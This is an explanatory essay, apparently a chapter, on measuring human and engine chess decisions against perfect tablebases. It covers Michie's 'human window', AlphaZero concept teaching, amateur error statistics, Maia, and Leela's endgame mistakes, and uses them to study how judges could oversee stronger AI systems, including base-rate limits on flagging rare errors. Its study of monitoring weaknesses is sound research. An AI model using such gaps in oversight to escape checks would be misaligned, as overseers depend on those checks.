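The three experts gave different explanations of the same correct moves. We can't use the table to choose between these explanations, because it doesn't divide a win into phases. The second writer questioned whether the divisions players use to explain a long win are real: "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" The writer was inclined to regard the whole win as one manoeuvre, but that doesn't help a human, who can foresee perhaps a tenth of it.

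This writer also recognised every short manoeuvre in the line but had no way to choose among them in the right order. The writer suspected that no organised pattern for doing this existed.

The most important thing the table taught this expert, the writer thought, was that queen against two bishops is a win unless the defender reaches a particular set-up that analysts had studied in the 1760s, or perhaps one of a few positions leading to it. A player who knows this will try to win where they might once have agreed to a draw.

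Learning whether an endgame is won is much easier than learning how to win it. An expert who knows the result can judge the starting position correctly and can recognise a serious error if it lets the defender reach the drawing set-up. But the expert probably won't know whether a quiet queen move in the middle of the win was good.

Three replies about one line of play are too little evidence to show that no good explanation exists. The second writer asked for more examples, and a longer study might have produced some agreement.

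### Michie's argument about correct but incomprehensible systems

Michie's general explanation for these difficulties was that a program can play an ending by looking everything up or by working everything out, but a person can do neither.

For queen against two bishops, the table that Michie's group planned needed 30,277,632 entries for each side to move, after allowing for symmetry. Someone reading one entry per second without stopping would need 350 days to get through the entries for one side. Calculating without a table is harder still, because if both players had just two sensible moves at every turn, a win of 71 moves would involve more than 10^42 possible lines.

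People memorize far less than a lookup table holds and search far less than a chess program does. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, cites an estimate that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 patterns. Michie used the term *human window* for the range between these extremes, where a method needs little enough memory and calculation for a person to use it. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, use the trade-off between memory and calculation in chess endings to ask which machine representations would count as equivalent to human thought.

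A system can be entirely correct and still lie outside this window, as a table does, so testing for correctness will not reveal the problem. Michie and Hayes-Michie considered it dangerous to give such systems tasks like air-traffic control or nuclear accident warning. Their condition was that both the computer and people should be able to interpret the knowledge it used.

They also doubted that a person could write that knowledge down. Experts are confident they can state the rules they follow, but in complex skills most of those rules are intuitive and inaccessible to them. Experts are much better at choosing instructive examples, which is how they train apprentices. Michie therefore proposed *induction*, in which a program produces general rules from examples, in a form that people can read.

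The standard induction program of the time, Ross Quinlan's ID3, turned examples into a decision tree, a series of questions about a position in which each answer determines the next question. For a hard problem, the tree could be correct but incomprehensible to a chess player.

Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie at Edinburgh, got around this by dividing the problem first. In *structured induction*, an expert splits a question into smaller ones and supplies examples for each, and the program builds a small tree for every part. One of his two test problems was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn on a7, one step from promotion. Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples. The solution had nine trees, covering recognisable themes such as a double attack or a threatened checkmate.

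Shapiro's structured rules classified every position correctly, including some that international masters would have found difficult. He also generated 50 trees without the structure, and these were completely accurate too. The comparison illustrates Michie's point that a player can learn from the structured rules but can only obey the unstructured trees.

The obvious objection is that Kopec and Shapiro already understood the ending well enough to divide it up. Michie and Hayes-Michie were most interested in *ultra-complex domains*, their term for domains where no effective human concepts exist and no expert can construct them, so nobody knows how to divide the problem.

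Stephen Muggleton, a colleague, wrote a program called CIGOL that was meant to invent the missing concepts itself. It tried to shorten a set of examples by introducing a new term, then prompted the user to name or reject the term. Michie and Hayes-Michie tested it on a task from what they called the easy end, recognising illegal positions with two kings and a white rook.

In one session the user entered two positions that were illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other. CIGOL first proposed a false general rule, which the user rejected. It then proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and the user named it "adjacent" when prompted.

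This demonstration depends on the user knowing the answers. A person can tell at once whether a rule about adjacent kings is always true, and whether "adjacent" is a sensible idea. With queen against two bishops, a rule could be checked against a table, but nobody could reliably judge whether its concepts were sensible, because a useful concept might look meaningless to someone who had never thought in those terms. When the researchers automated the user's role by accepting every suggestion, the programs usually ended up with some false rules.

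Even very small endings are hard to capture in a short set of rules. King and pawn against king has only about 82,000 positions with White to move. Haworth and Velliste (1998), in *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, note that programmers kept adding rules for it and finding some positions that the rules still got wrong. A strong master also missed a win in this ending.

### Teaching from the tables

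Between 1992 and 1995, the chess writer Nunn published three books based on Thompson's tables, covering more than twenty endings. Haworth and Velliste call the books ground-breaking and a prime example of what an analyst can do with the tables, such as correcting published studies, identifying new patterns and simplifying the theory of an ending for use in games. Nunn ended the third book confident that others would continue to explain endings in terms that are easier for people to understand.

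Nunn's approach leaves most of the work to the author. The table gives the facts about each position, and a grandmaster chooses which facts to present and in what order. The books show that a very good analyst with enough time can turn many tables into advice, but they don't measure how much their readers improved.

Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko tried to share that work between a person and a program in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010). They chose the mate with bishop and knight against a bare king, which club players struggle with. Their program learned rules from positions in the table and picked out cases that its rules failed to explain. A chess expert then explained the right answer in each case, and the program had to use that explanation when it revised its rules. Experts find it easier to explain a single case than to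 state general principles, for the reasons Michie had given.

The result was a prioritized list of goals for the attacker, with textbook-style instructions. Chess teachers who read the instructions considered them suitable for teaching. That is encouraging, but their opinion doesn't show whether pupils can learn from the instructions. Bishop and knight is also a favourable case, because players had known for centuries how to force this mate.

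### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. They tried to teach these ideas to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and tested whether the grandmasters had learned them.

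The researchers first had to find something to teach. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many continuations and prefers some to others. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues defined a *concept* as another list, v, that separates the preferred continuation from an inferior one. In the simplest case, they solved this problem:

- make v as small as possible, measured by adding up the absolute values of its entries;
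- subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the network's list for the position in the preferred line and z⁻ is its list for the position at the same step of the inferior line.

The first condition leaves most entries at zero, which favours simple concepts. The second requires the preferred line to contain at least as much of the concept as the other line.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then checked whether it agreed with the full version more often on new examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers discarded 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not seem specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones.

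Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts, with a different selection for each player. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the players had to infer each one from the moves.

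| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four experts improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the published counts imply at least 0.3 if one treats the concepts as separate observations. The gain is probably still real, but it is less certain than the reported error suggests.

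The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves in general, rather than learning the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems about right.

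The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the third phase grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a failure. They had evidently learned to notice the move but did not trust it enough to choose it.

The main difference from Roycroft's experiment is that a puzzle answer counted as "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The positions had too many pieces for any tablebase, so nobody could look up their minimax values. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, and they measure correct play only to the extent that AlphaZero was right.

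AlphaZero was probably right more often than the grandmasters, given its strength. But the researchers had searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart in Elo rating, the standard scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 0.61 points per game against the other. An answer key based on the slightly weaker version would therefore have been different for these positions.

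According to the preprint, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about accepting a loss of material in return for space, but apparently failed to apply the idea in a later puzzle on the same theme. In the later puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster rejected the advance because Black could reply with a rook move and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's line advances the pawn further and treats the rook as misplaced. AlphaZero is probably right, but the grandmaster's objection counts as a mistake because AlphaZero disagrees with it, whereas in a seven-piece ending a tablebase lookup would settle the argument.

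Grading with a tablebase would also be more lenient, because any move that keeps the value of the position would count as correct, and there are often several. This answer key accepted only AlphaZero's top move.

The table Roycroft studied had no errors, so he could not improve his score by copying them. AlphaZero can make errors, and a grandmaster who learned one would have scored just as well as one who learned an insight. If supervisors were trained this way, more successful training might make them less likely to object when AlphaZero makes a bad move.

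## Human errors across 25 million endgame decisions

Roycroft had a perfect answer key, but he was the only subject. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan used one to grade millions of ordinary decisions. They took every position with six or fewer pieces from two large collections of games and checked the player's move against a tablebase.

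One collection came from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play each other online, often with only three minutes each for the whole game. Its roughly 200 million games supplied 24.6 million decisions. About a million tournament games between the world's strongest players supplied another 880,000. Both figures exclude lost positions, where no move can make the result worse. Anderson and colleagues did not model the fifty-move rule in detail because they judged its effect on their results negligible.

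### Why an engine could not supply the answers

An engine could have graded every move of every game, not just the endings. Anderson and colleagues rejected this option because an engine may prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result, with perfect play and in practice. A player who chooses the second move has disagreed with the engine but has not made an error. (Engines also misplay solved endings now and then.)

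Strong chess engines often choose different moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared Stockfish, the leading chess engine, with a strong version of Leela Chess Zero on positions from human games. The two chose the same move only 47% of the time, so disagreement with a strong engine isn't enough to show that a move is an error.

Researchers who do use engine verdicts usually ignore small disagreements and count only large ones, which requires a cutoff. Engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, convert an advantage of c centipawns into an estimated chance of winning with a formula from Lichess:

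Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

They call a move good if it lowers this percentage by 10 points or less, and a mistake or blunder if the drop is more than 20. If a player in a level position loses a pawn for nothing, the estimate falls from 50% to about 41%. The move counts as good, although in many endings losing that pawn turns a draw into a loss. If a player's lead shrinks from six pawns to two, the estimate falls from 90% to 68%. That counts as a mistake, although the player may still have a forced win.

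Hebbar and colleagues excluded 60 of their 325 positions because the drop was between the two cutoffs. They write that people routinely disagree with the engine about such moves, often for good practical reasons.

### Blunder potential

Anderson and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty that would make sense outside chess. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are value-losing, its *blunder potential* is β = b/n, the chance that a player moving at random would make an error. It is always below 1 because at least one move keeps the value of the position.

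People do much better than random. To describe how much better, Anderson and colleagues imagined a player who is c times as likely to choose any given good move as any given bad one. The predicted error rate is then

b / (c(n − b) + b) = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The values of c that fit best are about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players.

In a position with 20 legal moves, 16 of which lose value, β is 0.8. For an amateur, each of the four good moves has 15 times the weight of a bad move, so the good moves total 60 and the bad moves 16. The predicted error rate is 16/76, or 21%. For a tournament player, each good move has 100 times the weight of a bad move, so the predicted error rate is 16/416, or about 4%.

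| Blunder potential | Predicted error rate, amateurs (c = 15) | Predicted error rate, top players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8.3% |
| 0.95 | 56% | 16% |

The formula fits the observed rates quite well for one with a single adjustable number. However, it treats a bad move that looks natural the same as one nobody would consider, and losing half a point the same as losing a whole one. Skill also doesn't fully explain the gap between 15 and 100, since tournament players usually have far more time than three minutes.

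### Difficulty, skill and the clock

In both collections, players with higher ratings make fewer errors, but the position also has a surprisingly large effect. Online players rated 1200 err less often at a given blunder potential than those rated 1800 do when the blunder potential is 0.2 higher, even though a player with a 600-point advantage would expect to score about 0.97 points per game. Tournament players rated 2700 err more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than online players rated 1200 do at 0.3.

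Skill still matters. At every level of blunder potential, a higher rating reduces the error rate by about the same proportion, and small differences add up over a game. If one player errs on 2% of moves and another on 4%, the first has a 45% chance of making at least one error over 30 moves and the second a 71% chance.

Time pressure also had a limited effect. Error rates rose sharply when players had less than about ten seconds left for the rest of the game, but beyond that, extra time made little difference. Players rated in the 1500s made fewer errors with 8 to 12 seconds left than with over a minute left in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher. Stronger players gained proportionally more from extra time.

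Surprisingly, players erred more often when they spent longer on a move. This held at every level of blunder potential and time remaining, and also when Anderson and colleagues compared decisions in the same position.

Three-minute games are poorly suited to studying careful thought, but the same pattern appears in longer professional games. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) examined more than 80,000 moves by players rated at least 2500, who had two hours or more for a game. Faster decisions were better on average, even after allowing for time pressure and two measures of difficulty. The paper used an engine to measure the quality of moves, so it is open to the objections above.

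Slow moves are probably worse because players slow down when they are unsure, often for good reason, rather than because thinking harms their play. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 12 million games and estimated, for each position, how much a deep engine search improves on a shallow one. Players thought longer where deeper search helped more, and this tendency was greater in strong players. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which both experts and novices found better moves when they had more time.

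Players spend some of that time on decisions that matter little. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), blitz players rated 2000 or more think longest when the best move is only about 10 centipawns better than the second best. In many such positions, either move would probably lead to the same result.

### Positions where stronger players do worse

Simple endings recur so often online that Anderson and colleagues could study individual positions, some of which had come up thousands of times. They expected the error rate in each to fall as ratings rose. In several of the most common positions, it stayed about the same across ratings, and in several others, stronger players were more likely to make an error than weaker ones.

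In each of the published examples, the player to move has a forced win and cannot end up with worse than a draw, so the stronger players could not have benefited from giving up the win, even as a calculated risk. Anderson and colleagues do not explain these errors. Perhaps stronger players know a rule of thumb that works in similar endings and fails in these, though that is a guess.

The result applies to amateurs playing fast, and grandmasters may not have the same blind spots. Still, it complicates plans to improve oversight by finding better judges. A better judge will usually help, but in some cases the better judge may be more likely to be wrong, and ratings don't help identify those cases.

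### Predicting the next error

Anderson and colleagues also tested how well a decision tree could predict errors, giving it different kinds of information in different runs. They built a set of 600,000 decisions, half of them errors, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
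| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty did not improve the program's predictions. Its accuracy was similar for tournament players, at 77%, and again came entirely from the measures of difficulty.

The measures of difficulty included how easily the opponent could go wrong in reply. This mattered most when Anderson and colleagues compared only positions with the same number of legal moves and the same number of bad ones. Information about replies alone then predicted errors with 70% accuracy, and adding ratings and time raised this to 71%. When only one move was good, players erred more often if the bad moves were hard to punish, presumably because the punishment was also hard to foresee. When only one move was bad, players erred less often if it was hard to punish, and Anderson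 and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

Ratings predicted errors better when the position was fixed. For each of the 25 positions with more than 500 recorded errors, the program predicted which players would err. Its accuracy averaged 62% using the player's rating, 54% using the clock times, and 63% using both. Ratings looked so weak in the first test partly because positions differ so much from one another.

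These figures help explain where errors come from, but they do not give a supervisor a practical way to detect them. Computing the blunder potential requires looking up every legal move in a tablebase, and that lookup already shows whether the chosen move was an error.

A system can warn of likely errors without a tablebase. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a neural network to predict errors from the board alone, with 68% accuracy on a balanced set. Adding ratings, clock times and an engine's evaluation of the position raised accuracy to 72%. For common positions, a larger network predicted whether more than a tenth of players would make an error, with 77% accuracy. An error here meant a move that reduced the estimated chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, so the network learned to predict errors based on an engine's evaluation, some of which would not be errors according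 to a tablebase.

Even a fairly accurate alarm produces many false alerts when errors are rare. If an alarm is right 75% of the time on both good and bad moves, and players err on 5% of moves, then out of 1,000 moves it would flag about 38 of the 50 errors and about 238 of the 950 good moves. Roughly one alert in seven would mark a real error.

### Programs that predict human moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's main project was Maia, a program that predicts the move a person will play rather than finding the best one. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in a different narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900.

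Ordinary chess engines predicted human moves poorly. Versions of Stockfish matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time, and the best version of Leela matched it 46% of the time. Maia matched it almost 53% of the time, but letting it search ahead made its predictions worse.

Weakening an engine did not make its play more human either. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far Stockfish could look ahead, the usual way to make an engine that amateurs can beat. The strongest versions still best predicted the moves of players at almost every level. A weakened engine may lose as often as a beginner, but it makes different mistakes. This matters for oversight experiments, where researchers may be tempted to use a weak program in place of a human judge.

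The nine versions of Maia learned separately, so their predictions could be inconsistent from one rating to the next. They might predict that a 1300-rated player would find the right move, a 1400-rated player would miss it, and a 1500-rated player would find it. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input. The new model's predicted chance of the correct move rose steadily with skill in 27% of a random sample of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

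Tang and colleagues regard steady improvement as the realistic pattern, since people gradually get better at chess. That is surely right over a whole game, but in the 2016 data it is sometimes false for individual positions. A model that predicted steady improvement everywhere would therefore be wrong about the positions where a strong judge is least reliable.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test. No program could get close to 100%, because two players of the same strength will often choose different moves in the same position.

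### What an engine's number means to a person

A judge who consults an engine sees an evaluation and perhaps a line of best moves. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) tried to measure how useful this is to people of different strengths.

Suppose the best move is better than the second best by Δ centipawns. Barthelemy assumes that a player picks the better of the two with probability

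p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ measures how coarse the player's judgement is. It is set to 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. If the gap is 50 centipawns, the expert finds the better move 99% of the time and the beginner 62%. Adding up −log₂ p over the next eight half-moves gives the *entropy* of the line, which runs from 0, if every move is obvious, to 8, if every move is a coin toss. Barthelemy treats anything above 4 as hard to handle.

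The roughly 9,500 test positions came from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners and intermediate players, the engine's line was usually too complex by this standard, whether the position was level or one side was well ahead. For experts, the difficult lines were concentrated in positions within 100 centipawns of equality, which made up about 64% of the total. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people and should take the user's skill into account.

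That recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. All the games were between elite players, and the differences between levels follow from the chosen values of Δ₀. Entropy also rates a choice between two equally good moves as the hardest, since p is then one half, but a player who cannot tell which of two winning moves the engine prefers has no practical problem. Blunder potential rates a position full of equally good moves as about as safe as a position can be.

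Results of real games are better evidence that an evaluation leaves something out. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, selected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rated within 10 centipawns of equal and that together occurred 16.1 million times in one month of Lichess games. After adjusting for the players' ratings, Park found that some positions favoured White and others Black. The typical difference was small, about two percentage points of White's score.

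To check that the differences were not noise, Park split the accounts into two separate groups and compared the results. Positions that favoured White in one group tended to favour White in the other. The disfavoured side also spent more time thinking. Park notes that this does not prove the positions themselves are harder for one side, because players who choose a particular opening may know it unusually well. Still, one player in an "equal" position tends to have slightly better practical chances, and which player that is can be predicted.

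### Choosing a move and judging one

Like Roycroft, the players in the 2016 study chose moves and did not judge anyone else's. Most chess research has the same limit. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 recent studies, of which 63 dealt with choosing a move, 10 dealt with reflection and confidence, and 7 measured whether people and AI work well together. They had no category for judging another player's move.

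The data support some conclusions about judging, because a player who makes an error has accepted a bad move, often after thinking about it. Someone who could reliably recognise value-losing moves would have rejected it and looked for another. Amateurs err about a fifth of the time in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8, so they must be failing to recognise quite a few bad moves, at least under time pressure.

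The records can't be used to calculate the share of bad moves that players would miss, because they contain only the moves played and not the bad moves that players considered and rejected. People may also be better at criticising a stranger's move than one they have just thought of.

A low error rate in choosing is even less informative. If only one of 20 legal moves is bad, the formula gives an amateur about a 1 in 290 chance of playing it. Most amateurs avoid the bad move because they can pick any of the other 19, and many will never have looked at it. If an adviser recommends that move, the judge has to see what is wrong with it, which may be very hard. Blunder potential measures the danger to someone choosing freely, which differs from the danger a judge faces.

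The 2016 study's closest test of judgement was an online quiz. Each question showed two endings from real games, along with the players' ratings and the time left. White had made an error in one of them, and participants had to say which without seeing the moves. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time, while the prediction program was right 79% of the time on the same task. People therefore have some sense of where errors are likely, which would help a supervisor decide what to check. The quiz did not test whether they would recognise the error if they saw the move.

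Hebbar and colleagues did ask for verdicts on particular moves, but their judges were language models. Each model received a position and a move and had to explain the move as a chess instructor would. With borderline cases excluded, Stockfish rated 41 of the 265 moves as bad. The counts below are calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the number of bad moves a judge would catch by flagging the same number of moves at random.

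| Judge | Moves it called bad | Bad moves caught, out of 41 | Expected from random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91 | 27 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 with chess tools | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with chess tools | 45 | 40 | 7 |

Without tools, GPT-5.4 did no better than chance, although its explanations sounded competent. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. With tools, it caught every bad move and raised only two false alarms. But the tools included Stockfish, the chess engine that had also supplied the answer key. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement mainly shows that a language model can use an engine's verdict, not that it has become a better judge of chess.

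## Superhuman programs scored against perfect play

The engines that supply answer keys for chess research also make mistakes. The most thorough count of such mistakes against a tablebase is for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that copies AlphaZero's method and had surpassed AlphaZero's published strength by 2020.

### How Leela chooses a move

Leela combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network produces a *policy*, which gives every legal move a probability of being best, and a *value*, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The network learned to produce them from millions of games Leela played against itself. Training adjusted the policy to match the moves the search settled on, and the value to match the results of the games.

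Leela could simply play the move with the highest probability. Normally it searches first, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each step, the program starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest Q + U until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. Q is the average value of the positions it has examined after that move. U is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

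U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability the policy gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, "total visits" is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c sets how much the search explores. The network evaluates the new position, and the program averages the result into the Q of every move leading to it. After the last step, Leela plays the move it tried most often.

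The policy therefore determines which moves the search tries first. As a move receives more visits, its bonus shrinks, and the choice depends more on the values. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately leaves many moves almost unexamined. Plaat describes how this upset researchers used to minimax search, which tries every move because a harmless-looking one may lead to a deep attack.

### Leela in three- and four-piece endings

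Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on three endings with three pieces and six with four. They counted a move as an error only if it worsened the result under perfect play, and they used every position in which the player to move could make such an error. No four-piece win takes more than 43 moves, so the fifty-move rule does not complicate the grading.

The study compared a strong network, the best available in May 2021, with a weak one from early in training. With 400 search steps, the strong network played all the three-piece endings perfectly. Of the 20.6 million test positions in the four-piece endings, it erred in 47,581 without search and in 714 with 400 steps.

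More than half of those 714 errors came from the king and pawn against king and pawn endgame, which had 4,733,080 test positions. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a thesis on the same experiments, also gives results for longer searches.

| Search steps per move | Errors, weak network | Errors, strong network | Strong network's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474,896 | 20,884 | 1 in 227 |
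| 400 | 41,763 | 423 | 1 in 11,200 |
| 800 | 28,678 | 129 | 1 in 36,700 |
| 1,600 | 19,066 | 52 | 1 in 91,000 |

The strong network did about as well without search as the weak one did with 1,600 steps of search. The weak network was also somewhat smaller, so training may not explain the whole difference.

Without search, the strong network missed some very short wins as well as long ones. It erred most often at distances to mate that few positions share, perhaps because it had seen few such positions in training, though Haque left that explanation untested. With 400 steps of search, the remaining errors in queen against rook were all in positions with a long distance to mate.

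Haque also tested one five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen, using a random 1% of its positions. With 400 steps, the strong network erred in 0.086% of the sampled positions, about 25 times its average rate with four pieces. Haque chose this ending partly because it contains very long wins, so the extra piece may explain only some of the increase.

### How search can repair a choice or spoil it

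In one published example, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1, and White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3. Black can force mate in three by moving the queen to g1. Leela's policy gave that move a probability of 0.097 and gave 0.107 to moving the queen to a1, which only draws, so without search Leela would have played the drawing move.

The network's values were much better, at 0.35 for Black after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move. That difference far outweighed the tiny difference in probability, so the search switched to the winning move after a few steps.

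Search instead made the move choice worse in a position with White's king on a3 and pawn on d2, and Black's king on b1 and pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares. The policy gave this move a probability of 0.356, slightly above the 0.348 for moving the king to b3, which only draws. But the network's value estimate was higher after the king move, at 0.146 against 0.105 after the pawn move, and with 400, 800 or 1,600 steps, search selected the king move.

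The pawn advance wins because both pawns promote, White then moves first, and three checks in a row win Black's new queen. This takes 15 half-moves, and the network's values stay close to zero for most of the line, jumping above 0.99 only at the last check. Until the search got that far, it averaged many estimates that made the winning move look like a draw. It found the win at around 2,200 steps and chose the right move from 2,700. A good club player could probably have calculated the line, since nearly every move in it is a pawn advance or a check.

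A longer search usually helps, but the improvement need not be steady. In one position from the five-piece sample, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 steps of search, then chose drawing moves until the search reached about 80,000 steps. A comparison of its choices at 400, 800 and 1,600 steps would have shown only drawing moves.

### Newer engines

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested a newer version of Leela and Stockfish 15.1, which also evaluates positions with a neural network. The tests included five-piece endings in which Black has only a pawn besides the king. Without search, Leela erred in 3.4% of the positions with bishop and knight against pawn, and Stockfish in 5.1%. Both improved a great deal in the four-piece endings that the researchers repeated with 400 steps of search.

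These results provide little evidence of how either engine plays at full strength. The researchers set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850 to make the comparison fair, and Stockfish lowers its rating by sometimes choosing a weaker move. The handicap probably explains why Leela's network made 173 errors with king and queen against a bare king, an ending that the strong 2021 network played perfectly.

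A human judge could have caught some of the errors at a glance. With queen and rook against pawn, 87% of Stockfish's errors in won positions came when White was attacking the pawn, which people would usually capture.

In tournaments, engines search far more than 1,600 positions per move and can often consult a tablebase, so they should almost never make mistakes in endings this small. The 2021 figures are most useful for showing a player whose errors are very rare but fully known.

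### What rare errors do to a judge

Suppose a judge catches 95% of value-losing moves and wrongly flags only 1% of sound ones. That would be very good, and the 95% is probably too high, because the errors a program still makes after searching tend to be hard to spot.

With 400 steps, the strong network made 423 errors in the pawn endings. The judge would catch about 402 of them but would also flag 47,327 of the 4,732,657 sound moves. Of about 47,700 flags, only 0.8% would be right. The same judge would do very differently with other players:

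| Player being judged | Errors | Flags raised | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak network, no search | 474,896 | 493,700 | 91% |
| Strong network, no search | 20,884 | 67,000 | 30% |
| Strong network, 400 steps | 423 | 47,700 | 0.8% |
| Strong network, 1,600 steps | 52 | 47,400 | 0.1% |

The judge's skill is the same in every row, so the flags become less reliable only because the player makes fewer errors. For half the flags in the third row to be right, the judge could wrongly flag only about one sound move in 11,800.

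If this judge overruled the player by replacing every flagged move with one of their own, they would do more harm than good unless over 99% of the replacements kept the value of the position. Online amateurs choose such moves less often than that, even when only a fifth of the legal moves are bad.

The flags are more useful for deciding which moves to check again. About 1 in 119 flagged moves is an error, compared with 1 in 11,200 moves overall. Having Leela search the flagged positions again with 1,600 steps would add about 4% to the total computation and should correct most of the errors the judge caught. This requires a better check, which for the strongest system may just mean giving it more time.

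Rare errors are also hard to discover. Someone who compared 1,000 randomly chosen moves by the 400-step player with the tablebase would have a 91% chance of finding no errors. If they found none, they might reasonably conclude that the player is perfect.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Before AlphaZero, programs could be among the best in the world and still play far from perfectly. When Romein and Bal solved awari, they checked the moves of two champion-level programs from the 2000 Computer Olympiad. According to Haque, both programs chose the right move more than 80% of the time.

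In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Connect Four, using 14,000 games of self-play for each, and compared their moves with a perfect solver's. Over 60 games, the programs matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, and every game had at least one mismatch. In a small sample of random positions, they matched it only 59% of the time.

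A move that differs from the solver's choice does not always worsen the result, since the solver picks the fastest win and the slowest loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), which uses the same solver, notes that this makes the test particularly strict. Kong and colleagues print one of the ordinary program's games move by move. The program missed the solver's choice on 8 of 39 moves, and 5 of those 8 changed the result that perfect play would produce, including the opening move, which turned a won game into a lost one.

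Such mistakes can lose a game of Connect Four without being obvious. Böck confirmed that, with perfect play, the first player wins only on the 41st of the board's 42 discs. A program learning from its own games may be unable to exploit an early error, and then it learns the wrong value for the position. In the self-play games of Kong and colleagues, players went on to win from 14% of the positions that were theoretically lost for them, and AlphaZero-style training would label those positions as wins.

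Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training. In Connect Four, this raised the match rate to 85% but still produced no perfect games.

It worked much better in Chomp, where players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. On a 10 × 11 board, the program's match rate rose from 47% to 100%, and all 60 games from the starting position were perfect. From random positions, however, the program still missed the solver's move in 6 of 35 cases.

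These were small training runs, and the researchers did not test the programs against people. The results show that this kind of training can leave many errors, but they do not show that a larger run would do the same.

### Nim, a game with a short formula

Nim is easier to solve than any of these games. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in every column. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

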